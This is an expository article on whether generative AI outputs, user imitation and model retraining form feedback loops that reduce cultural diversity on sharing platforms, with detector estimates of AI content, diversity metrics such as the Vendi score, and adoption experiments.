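# Feedback loops between generative AI outputs, user behaviour and cultural norms on sharing platforms

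## How generated content circulates on sharing platforms

Generative AI models produce text, images, music or video on request, and since about 2022 people have posted the results online in very large numbers. Other people like some of these posts and borrow the wording or look of the ones that do well. Companies also train later models on some of this material. These steps could form a cycle, and the worry is that it makes shared culture less varied, with pictures, songs and posts drifting towards whatever did well early on.

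Collective diversity is how much the works of a whole population differ from one another. It can fall even while each person's work becomes more original by that person's own standards, because many people can make the same improvement. Researchers call a fall in collective diversity homogenization.

Some sharing platforms developed around image generators. Civitai, launched in November 2022, hosts a gallery of AI images and a library of model variants made by users. Midjourney first offered its image generator through the chat service Discord, where newcomers could see other people's requests and results, and later added a web gallery. According to Oppenlaender (2024) in *The Cultivated Practices of Text-to-Image Generation*, that Discord community reached over 10 million users in less than a year. On Artbreeder, users combine existing pictures to make new ones. Visitors to these sites can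 often see how a picture was made and use it as a starting point for their own.

Art sites such as DeviantArt and Pixiv hosted drawings and paintings long before image generators were any good, and now show generated and hand-made pictures in the same searches. Some image businesses, such as the stock photograph licensor Getty Images, banned generated work. On general feeds such as LinkedIn, X, Facebook, TikTok and YouTube, and on music services such as Deezer, generated material is mixed in with everything else, often with no label, so a person can pick up a phrase or a style without knowing that a model produced it.

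### From prompt to post to copy

In September 2024 a Civitai user posted a picture of Smeagol from *The Lord of the Rings* lifting a dumbbell in a gym. Marble's *Trending Today, Forgotten Tomorrow* identifies its prompt as the site's most popular of the day.

The user began with a prompt, the text (sometimes with images) that tells a generative model what to make. The user asked for "a ridiculously buff, roided-out Smeagol wearing a sleeveless hoodie" and went on to describe the dumbbell and the gym. Many prompts also include words that mainly affect the picture's look rather than its subject, which Oppenlaender calls prompt modifiers. Users found by trial and error which ones made pictures more attractive, then compiled them into guides and lists for beginners. When Marble looked, the picture with the most reactions in Civitai's history also had a negative prompt, a list of things to leave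 out, including bad proportions and extra fingers.

The prompt goes to a base model, a general generative model such as Stable Diffusion on which users can build their own variants. Most such image models work by diffusion. They start from random noise and remove it step by step, using the prompt to guide each step. Different noise produces a different picture from the same prompt, so a user can make several and post their favourite. Curation, users' selection of some outputs over others, begins with that choice and continues when other people like or repost the picture.

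A user who wants a look that the base model handles badly can add a LoRA (short for low-rank adaptation), a small file that someone has trained on a few images of a particular style, person or subject. Training a LoRA leaves the base model's numbers unchanged and produces a small correction to add to them. If W is one of the model's tables of numbers, the LoRA supplies two thin tables, B and A, and the program uses W + BA in place of W. For example, if W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it contains a million numbers. If B has 1,000 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 1,000 columns, the LoRA needs only 16,000. Files that small are easy to share, and one popular LoRA can put the same face or brushwork into thousands of pictures made by different people.

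Once the picture is posted, it collects reactions. Reactions, downloads and remixes are popularity signals, which are visible or recorded counts of approval or use. A recommender system is the software that decides which posts each user sees and in what order. One of the simplest is a gallery sorted by reactions, while the feeds on TikTok and LinkedIn use predictions of what each user will watch or respond to.

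Suppose a second user sees the Smeagol picture near the top of the page, copies its prompt and replaces Smeagol with Gandalf. Or the user feeds in the picture itself and asks for a variation. Either way, the result is a remix, a new work that starts from an existing one, and it goes back into the same gallery, where users can react to it too.

### How much generated material people post

Nobody has a complete count of the generated content on sharing platforms. The best recent figures for text come from AI detectors, programs that use patterns in wording to estimate whether a model wrote something. These figures depend heavily on whose posts are in the sample.

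Pangram, an AI-detection company, is the source of the much-quoted figure that more than 40% of LinkedIn posts over 250 words were flagged as fully AI-generated. Its chief executive, Spero (2026), reported the result in July in *AI Content Is Everywhere on Social Media, Especially LinkedIn*. The sample was 1,002,627 posts from five platforms, all seen by people who installed Pangram's Chrome extension after its April launch and agreed to share their scans. The company counted each post once and excluded those under 50 words. The rate across the whole sample was 13.8%, but that average depends heavily on what these users happened to browse. Reddit supplied 36.7% of the items, most of them replies, and the detector judged 98.1% of those replies human. Among top-level Reddit posts, it flagged 11.6% as AI.

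In 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests*, Spero estimated that the detector wrongly flags about one human text in 10,000. If the company's own estimate is right, that would be at most a hundred or so posts in the whole sample, too few to matter much. Who installs the extension matters more. Spero argued that the result is a lower bound, since people who care enough to install a detector probably mute or block AI posters. That's plausible, but the result could also be too high, because people whose feeds are already full of generated posts have the most reason to install one. PPC Land, a marketing news site, compares Pangram's figure with a higher one from Originality.ai, another detection company, which judged 53.7% of 3,368 long LinkedIn posts "likely AI" in January 2026. Those posts came from just 99 influential profiles, so the figure describes prominent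 posters rather than LinkedIn as a whole.

GPTZero, a competitor of Pangram, has a larger and newer sample. *Scrolling through ghosts* (Cui, 2026) covers 43 million posts that users of GPTZero's browser extension scanned between February and October 2026. From July to October, the tool flagged 18% of posts on five platforms as AI. The table compares its rates with Pangram's, which the technology news site The Decoder published by platform and length. A dash means that the set of figures doesn't include that platform.

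| Platform | Pangram, 50–250 words | Pangram, over 250 words | GPTZero, July–October |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 30% | 41% | 42% |
| Medium | 28% | 31% | – |
| X | 9% | 29% | 13% |
| Reddit | 3% | 13% | about 5% |
| Substack | 12% | 10% | – |
| Facebook | – | – | 25% |
| YouTube | – | – | about 5% |

Both companies put LinkedIn far ahead of X and Reddit. The trend over time is less clear. Hutchinson (2026), in *More than 40% of LinkedIn posts flagged as AI-generated*, reports that GPTZero's figures rose from about 10% early in the year to 19% by July, then levelled off at 18% to 19%. The first figure covers only LinkedIn, X and Reddit, while the later ones also include Facebook and YouTube. Adding these platforms probably doesn't explain the rise, since the unweighted average of the later rates for the original three is 20%. Changes in who used the extension or what they browsed might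 explain some of it.

For *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026), Pew Research Center ran an AI detector on a random sample of 10,000 English-language web pages from the July 2026 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. One page in ten showed significant signs of AI authorship, as did more than a third of the pages published since ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The detector also flagged about 1% of .com pages from January 2021, before ChatGPT, which gives a rough idea of how often it mistakes human writing for AI. The sample consists of web pages rather than social media posts, but the archive is still relevant because developers build training data from it. For example, LAION, the collection of captioned images used to train Stable Diffusion, was built from Common Crawl.

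Fully AI-generated music makes up a much larger share of uploads to Deezer than of streams. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reports that Deezer's own detector finds nearly 90,000 such tracks arriving every day, more than half of all deliveries on peak days, yet they get only 1% to 3% of streams. Deezer judged up to 85% of those streams fraudulent in 2025. It also keeps these tracks out of its recommendations, so their low share doesn't show what listeners would choose if the ranking treated all tracks alike. A second Deezer release, *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026), covers more than 53,000 people who joined from other services in October. Nearly 57% of them already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists, while in a separate survey 74% of streaming users thought they had none. One track isn't many, but the difference suggests that people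 add generated music without noticing.

No comparable share is available for video. TikTok (2025) announced in November that it had labelled over 1.3 billion videos as AI-generated, and by the following July the count had passed three billion, according to Khusoko (2026). The labels come from creators' own disclosures, TikTok's detection models and Content Credentials, which is metadata attached to a file that records that AI made it. The count is cumulative and detection keeps improving, so the growth reflects both more AI video and better labelling. *TikTok Shows 3x More AI Slop Than YouTube, Report Finds* (Southern, 2026) describes a test by Kapwing, which sells video-editing software. Using a new account, Kapwing classed 59% of the videos in TikTok's For You feed as "AI slop", a dismissive name for low-quality generated material, and found about a third of that rate on YouTube. A new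 account has no history, so the test measures what the recommender system shows a new user, and regular users may see something quite different.

The available figure for image communities is cruder, because it counts images generated, whether or not users post them. Marble repeats Civitai's claim that its users generate up to 10 million images a day.

### What makes it a loop

A feedback loop is a cycle in which what a system puts out changes the inputs that determine what it puts out next. A microphone too close to its own loudspeaker is the familiar case. On a sharing platform, this month's posts would have to change what people ask for next month, or what the models can make. Roughly:

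next month's posts = F(this month's posts, the tools, everything else in people's lives)

A feedback loop exists only if the posts people share affect what is posted later. One could test for this, as a thought experiment at least, by hiding every user's posts from other users and from the companies that train models, then checking whether the next month's posts differ from what they would otherwise have been.

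Much similarity would remain after that test. Two strangers who ask the same model for a cosy cabin in the snow may get nearly identical images without either copying the other. Oppenlaender notes that Midjourney's third version had a recognisable style and reports the concern that all AI art could begin to look the same, which could happen without any imitation. This would still be homogenization, but it starts with the tool and stays about the same until the tool or its use changes, whereas a feedback loop could increase it month after month.

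A passing trend is harder to distinguish from a feedback loop, because people copy each other during a trend too. Marble describes hits on Civitai that disappear as quickly as they came. A craze like this may well be a small loop while it lasts. The long-term questions are whether anything remains after people tire of a subject such as muscular Smeagols, and whether the next batch of pictures starts from a narrower range than the last. If each fad is replaced by a different one, fads may even keep a gallery varied over the year.

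People also use "feedback loop" more loosely. Fortune (2024) covered LinkedIn's "collaborative articles", which the platform generated with AI and then gave users incentives to expand. Users added AI-written text of their own, and a digital designer in Romania saw this as an absurd feedback loop. AI text prompting more AI text is only half of a loop, because the users' contributions would also have to change what the system writes next.

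Practices that spread by copying can also become conventions or norms. A convention is a way of making or describing things that members of a community follow because others do or because it works. Adding the usual modifiers to a prompt is a convention if nobody minds when a user leaves them out. A norm is a convention that people also expect each other to follow, and they approve or disapprove accordingly. In July 2026 LinkedIn, which has the highest measured share of AI writing, gave users a way to express disapproval by flagging posts as "AI slop". LinkedIn doesn't object to all uses of AI, though. The LinkedIn executive Srinivasan, quoted in Fortune (2026), said that many people use AI to refine their thoughts, that this isn't always bad, and that the tool would also let authors know when their own posts sound inauthentic. Whether a practice is a norm depends on how people treat those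 who break with it, which can't be learned from counting how common the practice is.

### The argument in five premises

The case for expecting homogenization goes like this:

1. People reuse what they see succeed.
2. Ranking shows successful items to more people.
3. Creators gain by copying successful items.
4. Popular outputs shape later models.
5. Exposure shifts what people like and expect.

Conclusion: collective diversity falls over time.

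Oppenlaender's chapter covered much of this early on. It describes communities that share prompts, and it warns that synthetic images shared in bulk could taint the training data of later models. To explain the change in expectations, it borrows an idea from product research that people come to take for granted the features that first excited them, as happened with the iPhone's touchscreen.

A feedback loop could exist even if some of these premises are false. Premise 1 could drive a loop alone, in a community with no ranking and no money, as long as people look at each other's work. Ranking would speed up that loop by concentrating attention on fewer things to copy, and payment would speed it up by giving people a reason to copy them. Premise 4 describes a slower loop through the tools, which could run even if no user ever imitated another. Premise 5 describes one through the audience. Some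 premises may also hold on one platform but not on another. Deezer's ranking works against generated tracks, and Spero mentions a LinkedIn executive's announcement that the platform would downrank AI-generated posts.

Even if all five are true, the conclusion doesn't follow yet, because they cover only forces that narrow a culture, and other forces widen it. People get bored, developers release new base models, and users train new LoRAs. Some creators avoid anything that looks like AI, and Civitai users seem to reward the odd and unexpected. Oppenlaender suggests that the sheer volume of synthetic media makes it harder for any aesthetic trend to last, which is hard to reconcile with the fear that everything will look the same.

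A toy calculation helps here. Let D be collective diversity on whatever scale one likes, h the share of it that imitation removes each month, and v the amount that novelty adds. Then

next month's D = (1 − h) × D + v

and D settles where losses and gains balance, at v/h. If imitation removes 10% a month and novelty adds 5 units, the resting point is 50. A culture that starts at 80 sinks towards 50, and one that starts at 30 climbs towards it. The argument therefore needs a further premise, that the forces towards variety are the weaker ones at the culture's present level of diversity, and even then the fall could stop at a lower plateau well short of collapse. Evidence that people copy each other's prompts would show that h is above zero. It would leave v unknown.

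## How diversity is measured

Whether a gallery has become less diverse depends on how one measures diversity. Suppose 91% of the pictures in gallery A are portraits and nine other subjects make up 1% each, while gallery B has four subjects at 25% each. Gallery A covers more subjects, but two randomly chosen pictures show different subjects only 17% of the time in A, compared with 75% in B.

*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) uses a framework that splits diversity into variety (the number of categories), balance (how evenly items are spread across them) and disparity (how different the categories are from one another). Gallery A has more variety and gallery B more balance. Disparity depends on the subjects, since cats, dogs, wolves and foxes differ less from one another than cats, cathedrals, storms and teapots do.

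Diversity across works is different from the originality of a single work. *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) describes an online experiment in which some writers of short stories could get ideas from a language model. Evaluators rated these writers' stories as more creative, but the stories were more similar to each other.

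Measured diversity also depends on which aspect of the works one compares. A thousand Midjourney pictures could share the same glossy lighting and show a thousand different subjects. Two essays can make the same argument without sharing a sentence. A fall in the diversity of wording or visual style is therefore weak evidence that the range of ideas has narrowed.

### Counting words

The type-token ratio divides the number of distinct words in a text, V, by the total number of words, N:

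TTR = V / N

The type-token ratio, the number of distinct words divided by the total number of words, is the most common measure of vocabulary richness, according to *Is Trump's Vocabulary Poor?* (2026). Its weakness is that it falls as a text gets longer, because writers reuse words more often than they introduce new ones. *Entropy and type-token ratio in gigaword corpora* (2024) explains this with Heaps' law: vocabulary grows like N^β, where N is the total number of words and β is below 1, so the ratio changes like N^(β−1). If β were 0.5, a collection 100 times as long would have a ratio one tenth as high, even if people wrote in the same way.

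The effective number of words takes account of how often each word appears. If p is a word's share of the text, then

effective number = exp(−Σ p log p)

The part in brackets is the Shannon entropy, which is high when a randomly chosen word is hard to guess. Taking the exponential converts it to an effective number of words. A text that uses 1,000 words equally often has an effective number of 1,000, while one that mostly repeats a few words has a far lower number. The same formula works for subjects, and gives about 1.6 for gallery A and 4 for gallery B. Small samples miss rare words, which makes the number too low. The formula also treats "happy" and "glad" as no more alike than "happy" and "carburettor". *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) raises the same problem with the ecological indices behind this measure, which ignore how similar two species are.

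The compression ratio measures repetition with an ordinary file compressor such as gzip:

compression ratio = original size / compressed size

Compression ratio is a text's original size divided by its compressed size. Repetitive text shrinks more, so a high ratio means low diversity. In *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity*, Shaib, Govindarajan and colleagues (2024) found that the ratio captures much of the same information as slower measures of repeated phrases. But it misses ideas that people repeat in new words, and it depends on length. In a sample of news articles averaging 452 words, the ratio was 2.6, against 2.3 for human-written summaries averaging 52 words. The higher ratio doesn't mean the articles covered a narrower range of news. Shaib and colleagues conclude that such scores can't be meaningfully compared when text lengths differ, and suggest cutting all texts to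 the same length as a crude fix.

### Comparing meaning and appearance

Researchers use embeddings to compare images, or texts that share no words. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text or image. A model called an encoder produces embeddings so that similar items lie close together. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two embeddings. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

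The usual summary is the mean similarity over all pairs of n works:

mean pairwise similarity = Σ sim(i, j) / [n(n − 1)/2]

Subtracting the mean pairwise similarity from 1 gives the mean pairwise distance, which is higher when the works are more diverse but hardly changes once a collection is varied. With m equally common and completely different subjects, the distance between two random works averages 1 − 1/m. Doubling the number of subjects from two to four raises this average from 0.5 to 0.75, but doubling it from 50 to 100 raises the average only from 0.98 to 0.99.

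Su and colleagues tested 21 embedding-based measures on datasets whose variety, balance and disparity they controlled. Mean pairwise distance is the most popular measure, but several others outperformed it on all three components, and the researchers recommend against using it. Its performance also varied with the encoder. The tests used simulated data and Wikipedia sentences, so the ranking may not hold for images, but the result is a good reason not to rely on mean pairwise distance alone.

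Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, extend the effective number to items that are partly alike. One puts the similarity of every pair of works into an n × n table K, with 1s on the diagonal for each work's similarity to itself. One then divides K by n and finds the eigenvalues, λ, which describe how the variation divides among independent directions. They add up to 1, so they can take the place of the shares p:

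Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ log λ)

A collection of n works scores n if they have nothing in common and 1 if they are identical. For four images in which every pair has similarity s, the table has one eigenvalue of (1 + 3s)/4 and three of (1 − s)/4. At s = 0.5 the eigenvalues are 0.625, 0.125, 0.125 and 0.125, and the score is about 2.9. At s = 0.9 they are 0.925, 0.025, 0.025 and 0.025, and the score is about 1.4, which means the collection has in effect little more than one distinct image.

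Measured diversity depends on how one defines similarity. In *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026), a version of the Vendi score for 73 AI-built websites was 12.0 using the full pages and 16.3 using the shallowest crop of each page. A single score also doesn't show what disappeared. *Narrowing the Horizon* (Peter, Simperl and Devlin, 2026) therefore combines mean pairwise distance with a count of how often language models mention each of 48 climate topics, to show which topics become more or less common.

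### Rarity and range

Rarity describes one work in relation to others. A work is rare if few others lie near it in embedding space:

rarity = 1 / p(x)

Here p(x) is the estimated density of works around the embedding x. In *Dynamics of collective creativity in AI art competitions*, Youngblood, Nusz and Simon (2026) used this measure for images from Artbreeder's remix parties, where users build on each other's pictures. They estimated the density from the odd-numbered parties and scored images from the even-numbered ones, so no image affected its own score. They point out that an unusual image may be innovative or just incoherent model output.

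The convex hull measures the range of a whole collection. In two dimensions it is the shape that a rubber band makes when stretched around a set of pins. In general it contains every weighted average of the works' embeddings:

hull = all points Σ aᵢxᵢ, with every aᵢ ≥ 0 and Σ aᵢ = 1

The volume of the convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains every work's embedding, measures the range of the works, and those at its corners define the frontier. Zhou, Lee and Gu (2025), in *Who expands the human creative frontier with generative AI*, had a model describe each picture in words so that they could measure its ideas separately from its style. They embedded the descriptions and reduced each embedding from 384 numbers to five, since computing a hull in hundreds of dimensions is impractical. They also included 21,384 descriptions of historical paintings in every hull, so that an artist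 got no credit for an idea already within the range of those paintings.

Adding a work can never shrink the hull, which is its main weakness as a measure of diversity. Rick, Heyman and colleagues (2025), in *How far afield should you go when being creative?*, use a two-dimensional version and find, as one would expect, that the area grows as a person explores more ideas. A single outlying picture can stretch the hull, while a thousand near-copies in the middle leave it unchanged. The hull also misses new combinations of familiar things, and Zhou and colleagues give the example of Picasso's synthesis of Western and African art, which might not lie at an extreme. Hull volume performed worst of the measures that Su and colleagues tested, although they had reduced the embeddings to only two dimensions.

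Average rarity and range can move in opposite directions. Suppose five pictures sit on a line at −10, −5, 0, 5 and 10, where 0 is the most ordinary subject and distance from 0 represents rarity. If users then add ten pictures at −1, ten at 1 and one at 12, the average distance from 0 falls from 6 to about 2.4, while the range grows from 20 to 22.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average novelty | 6 | 2.4 |
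| Mean pairwise distance | 10 | 3.8 |
| Range covered | 20 | 22 |

Diversity can be measured by what exists on a platform or by what people are likely to come across, and the two measures can give different results. If a gallery keeps all its pictures and adds a few stranger ones along with many similar ones, its range grows, but a visitor who looks at a few random pictures will see much more of the same. Zhou and Lee (2024), in *Generative artificial intelligence, human creativity, and art*, report a pattern of this kind, in which average novelty fell while peak novelty rose. For the feedback loop, what people come across probably matters more, since they can only copy what they see.

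### Corpus size and text length

Generative tools let people post much more, so comparisons over time often involve collections of very different sizes. A larger collection tends to have a lower type-token ratio and a larger hull, and its Vendi score has a higher maximum. The usual solution is to compare samples of equal size. Zhou and colleagues randomly dropped about 48% of the AI users' pictures to match the output of similar artists who didn't use AI. Equal-sized samples are suited to testing whether each AI user's picture was as likely to add something new as another artist's, but the full collection is still the right one for measuring what AI users added to the total range of ideas. A standard bootstrap can draw the same item more than once, which lowers the diversity score.

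Text length may account for some of the evidence that online writing has become more alike since ChatGPT. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (Liu and Shu, 2026) re-examines Liu's earlier study of 6.06 million comments on two Reddit forums, r/AskConservatives and r/AskALiberal. That study found that similarity among right-wing users in the conservative forum rose above its earlier trend after December 2022, while similarity among left-wing users in the liberal forum changed far less. It used mean pairwise similarity with DeBERTa-v3, an encoder not trained to compare sentences.

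DeBERTa places nearly all comments in one small region. Two random comments had a similarity of 0.92, compared with 0.11 under mpnet, an encoder built for comparing sentences. Longer comments also lie closer to the centre of DeBERTa's region. Liu and Shu took 20,000 comments of at least 150 words and cut each one to lengths between 10 and 150 words. Mean similarity rose from 0.904 at 10 words to 0.968 at 150, even though the writers and topics stayed the same. That increase is eight times the size of the break in the original study.

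The right-wing users' comments shrank from an average of 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022, then roughly stopped shrinking. The shrinking made similarity, as measured with DeBERTa, appear to fall steadily. When it stopped, measured similarity levelled off above what the earlier trend predicted, which looked like homogenization.

To find out how much of the difference between the two groups came from comment length, the researchers replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length from anywhere in the data. This placebo reproduced 81% of the difference. In another test, they built artificial forums from a single pool of comments, cut to match the real lengths in each month, and these reproduced 78%. They then corrected the measure for length by sorting comments into five length bands, calculating similarity within each band and averaging the results. The difference was no longer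 statistically significant under any of three encoders, and neither group showed a break after ChatGPT's release.

The same error appeared on the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, but there the answers had grown longer. On two large technical sites, Super User and Unix & Linux, similarity jumped by about 1.6 standard deviations after November 2022. The length-only placebo jumped by 1.9 and 2.1, so the change in length could explain all of the apparent homogenization.

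The most doubtful findings come from studies that track the raw similarity of text on a platform over time, especially with encoders like DeBERTa. Liu and Shu reviewed 31 studies and rated 10 as having at least a medium risk of this error. Six of the 10 were among the 12 studies that compared periods, and as far as Liu and Shu could verify, none of those 12 had adjusted its similarity scores for length. A high rating means that the conditions for the error are present, not that the result is wrong. They rated none at risk among the 14 studies that compared groups at one time and used a commercial encoder or one trained to compare sentences.

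Results from randomized experiments hold up fairly well. The effect that Doshi and Hauser found appeared under all three encoders, even DeBERTa. However, it reversed under a common correction, which subtracts the average embedding and then rescales the remainders to equal length. The AI-assisted stories lay closer to the average, so rescaling exaggerated the small differences between them and made them look more diverse than the unassisted stories. Liu and Shu recommend skipping the rescaling, comparing texts of similar length and always reporting the placebo.

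Even after correcting for length, shared news can raise measured similarity. Across 30 US political events, similarity between comments in different threads rose in the week of the event and the week after, but the effect was gone by the sixth week. Similarity within threads didn't rise, which suggests that people were discussing the same news rather than starting to write alike.

The paper is stronger evidence against the original finding than for the claim that nothing changed, because it covers two platforms and Liu and Shu chose their corrected measure after seeing the problem. Image embeddings don't have this particular flaw, because a picture has no word count. But the length of prompts can change as users learn new techniques, so a claim that prompts are converging needs the same checks.

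### A changing mix of users

A platform can also become more uniform because different people join it, even if nobody changes what they make. *Understanding the Impact of AI Generated Content on Social Media* (2024) measured the diversity of tags on the art site Pixiv with the Gini index, which rises as a few tags take a larger share. The index rose from 0.85 to 0.90 by April 2023, but only from about 0.83 to 0.86 when adult works were excluded, so part of the decline in diversity came from a growing share of adult works. On Reddit, people who first commented after December 2022 wrote 73% of the later comments in r/AskConservatives, and Liu and Shu found newcomers' comments slightly more alike than those of established users. Following the same people over time helps separate changes in who uses a platform from changes in what people make, but it leaves out newcomers, who may copy the most.

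The spread of AI tools is itself a change in the mix. Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, give a formula for its effect. Let x be the share of people who use a given tool. D_H is the mean distance between two works made without it, D_A the distance between two works made with it, and D_HA the distance between one of each. Then

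collective diversity = (1 − x)² D_H + x² D_A + 2x(1 − x) D_HA

The weights are the chances of drawing each kind of pair. If D_H is 0.6, D_A is 0.3 and D_HA is 0.5, diversity falls from 0.6 when nobody uses the tool to 0.475 when half of people do and 0.3 when everyone does. If D_HA is 0.7, diversity rises to 0.62 at 20% adoption, then falls to 0.3 at full adoption. In both cases, adoption alone changes diversity, without anyone copying anyone else.

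### What would count as evidence of a loop

A rise in AI use alongside a fall in diversity is therefore not enough to establish a feedback loop. In the formula, a one-time shift to AI tools changes x but not the three distances. A feedback loop would lower D_A, meaning that works made with the same version of the same tool would become more alike from month to month. To show this, a study would need several measurements taken after adoption had levelled off, using samples of equal size and, for text, works of similar length. It would also have to account for outside causes, such as a new film that many people want to make pictures about.

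A study that finds a fall in diversity would then have to connect it to what people saw or what the models trained on. Artbreeder helps with this because it records which images went into each remix, so researchers can trace a remix back to the starting picture. These records show that people built on earlier work, but not that the collection would have been more varied if they hadn't.

To test for a feedback loop, researchers could give several groups the same tool and tasks, show some groups what their members had made in earlier rounds, and hide it from the others. If there is a loop, the work of the groups that see earlier rounds should become less diverse than the work of the others, and the difference should grow over the first few rounds. To test the effect of ranking, researchers would show all groups earlier work but show only some of them the most popular items first. To test the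 effect of retraining, they would compare successive models trained with and without the platform's popular posts, keeping everything else equal.

On a live platform, the best substitute may be to compare a site that suddenly hides its like counts or prompts with a similar site that doesn't. The comparison could even reveal a feedback loop in which imitation and novelty had already reached a balance. Diversity would be flat before the change, but it should start to recover once people could no longer see what to copy.

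## What adopting the same tools does to variety

People who use the same generative model tend to make similar things, even if they never see each other's work. This effect doesn't need a feedback loop, so anyone looking for a loop first has to know how large the effect is.

The best-known evidence is Doshi and Hauser's experiment, in which 293 people each wrote an eight-sentence story for teenage and young adult readers. Some writers worked alone, some could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence idea, and the rest could ask for up to five. About 88% of those with the option took at least one idea. Another 600 people rated the stories. Access to five ideas raised ratings of novelty by 8.1% and of usefulness by 9.0%. Usefulness included suitability for the audience and the chance that a publisher would develop the story. Writers who had scored low on a creativity test gained the most, and the top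 scorers gained little.

Doshi and Hauser measured similarity by comparing each story's embedding with the average embedding of the other stories in its group. On a scale from 0 to 100, access to one AI idea raised similarity by 0.87 points and access to five raised it by 0.72. The unaided writers' scores spanned only 8.1 points, so these increases equal 10.7% and 8.9% of that range. Stories by writers with access to AI were also about 5% closer to the model's ideas than unaided stories were, which suggests that the writers stayed near the ideas they started with. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which each writer does better by taking an idea from the model but the group produces less varied stories.

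In *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (2026), de Rooij and Biskjaer pooled 61 results from 19 studies that compared people working with and without generative AI. They found a small but statistically significant homogenization effect, which publication bias didn't explain. *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), a conference paper on the same analysis, puts the effect at d = 0.334, meaning that similarity was about a third of a standard deviation higher with AI. If the scores in both conditions follow bell curves of equal width, a random score from the AI condition would be higher than a random score from the other condition about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if AI made no difference.

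How much generative AI reduces variety depends on the task. *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the effect was strongest when people solved a defined problem, such as improving public transport, and weaker for open-ended exercises, such as listing uses for a paperclip. The few studies of work produced outside the laboratory, such as published essays and artworks, also showed a small loss of diversity. Most of the evidence concerns text and very little concerns music, so the average effect may not apply to music-sharing sites.

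Having people use different chatbots may not do much to preserve variety. Dolan also describes an experiment by Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett, who gave the same creativity tests to 22 chatbots and 102 people. The chatbots' answers were more alike than the people's, probably because companies train their models on overlapping data.

### How the loss grows with adoption

Most of these studies compare people who have AI with people who don't. On a real platform, both groups are present and their proportions change. Nguyen and colleagues set out to measure how collective diversity changes as more people adopt a tool.

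Their participants either proposed creative scientific hypotheses or wrote three- to five-sentence stories using three given words. One task asked why the stars might be disappearing from the night sky one by one. People suggested that aliens were draining the stars' energy, that a massive cloud was passing in front of them, or that the world was an illusion and its artist was erasing them. The model's answers were an invisible sheet of dark matter, a living sheet of organisms resembling dark matter, and a living wave of dark matter.

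In a follow-up study, three people sorted batches of 20 hypotheses into groups that expressed much the same idea. They found an average of 7.5 groups in a batch of unaided human answers, compared with 1.8 in a batch taken directly from GPT-5.4. The automatic diversity measure had a correlation of 0.98 with their sorting across the ten batches.

Collective diversity is a property of pairs of works, so it doesn't change in proportion to adoption. If a share x of people use a tool, the chance that two randomly chosen works both come from users is x². Doubling the number of users therefore quadruples the share of such pairs. In Nguyen and colleagues' formula, the average distances are D_H between unaided works, D_A between works made with the tool and D_HA across the two. Collecting its terms by powers of x gives

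collective diversity = D_H + 2(D_HA − D_H)x − (2D_HA − D_H − D_A)x²

The x term matters most when few people use the tool. It is positive if works made with the tool differ more from unaided works than unaided works do from each other, so early adopters can add variety by making things that nobody else was making. The x² term represents crowding. With the similarity measure that Nguyen and colleagues used, the second bracket can't be negative, so the curve is either straight or bends downwards. Where diversity is falling, each extra 10% of adoption reduces it by at least as much as the previous 10% did. Average quality changes in a straight line as adoption rises, because quality is a property of single works.

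The numbers for people who simply copy the model's answer show how strong the bend can be. In the follow-up work with GPT-5.4, diversity at full adoption was about 33% of the unaided level, but at 50% adoption it was still about 83%. The two figures come from slightly different sets of tasks, so they are only roughly comparable. Together they imply that a copied answer differs from an unaided one about as much as two unaided answers differ from each other. The x term then almost vanishes, and as a share of the unaided level

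collective diversity ≈ 1 − 0.67x²

Diversity falls by about 17 percentage points as the first half of the population adopts the same tools, and by another 50 as the second half does. A platform could therefore still look varied for quite a while and then lose variety quickly.

Nguyen and colleagues simulated these adoption rates by mixing works from people who had to use AI with works from people who couldn't. Real users choose whether to use AI, and those who accept help may differ from those who refuse it. The researchers therefore let 150 new participants choose, 50 for each of three kinds of help. Half of those offered a finished answer accepted it, and diversity was 84% of the unaided level, compared with 83% in the simulation. Results for the other two kinds of help were similarly close to the simulation. Quality was consistently lower than the simulation predicted, so self-selection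 seems to affect quality, but it made little difference to diversity.

### Dividing the work between person and model

Copying is the extreme case, but Nguyen and colleagues also tested four ways of sharing the work between a person and the open-weight model Qwen3-235B. The person edited the model's draft, wrote a draft for the model to edit, supplied ideas for the model to write up, or wrote up the model's ideas. Each combination of task and method produced about 50 works.

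Copying the model's output raised average quality the most and saved the most time, but it also reduced diversity the most. Editing the model's draft, or having the model edit one's own, preserved more diversity than copying but less than working alone. Among people who used the model, diversity was highest for those who took ideas from it and wrote the final version themselves. Even at full adoption, their hypotheses were more diverse than unaided ones, and their stories were only slightly less diverse. Diversity was lower for both hypotheses and stories when people supplied the ideas and the model did the writing.

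That is surprising if one thinks of ideas as the creative part and writing as mere execution. But a person who writes up a borrowed idea can drop it, change it or add something from their own life, while a model that writes up a person's idea tends to take it in a familiar direction. The small loss for stories also fits what Doshi and Hauser found, since their writers took ideas from a model and then wrote the stories themselves.

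Nguyen and colleagues summarise the model's influence with a number λ between 0 and 1. They treat jointly made works as a mixture in which a share λ resembles the model's own output and the rest resembles unaided work. In this simplified picture, diversity depends on influence and on the share of people who use the tool, x, only through their product, λx. A tool that half of people copy outright (x = 0.5, λ = 1) therefore has the same effect on diversity as one that everyone uses with half the influence (x = 1, λ = 0.5), so counting users is not enough to predict a tool's effect. When the researchers predicted diversity for a way of working that they had left out of the data, including λ and the properties of the model's output cut the average error from 0.031 to 0.016.

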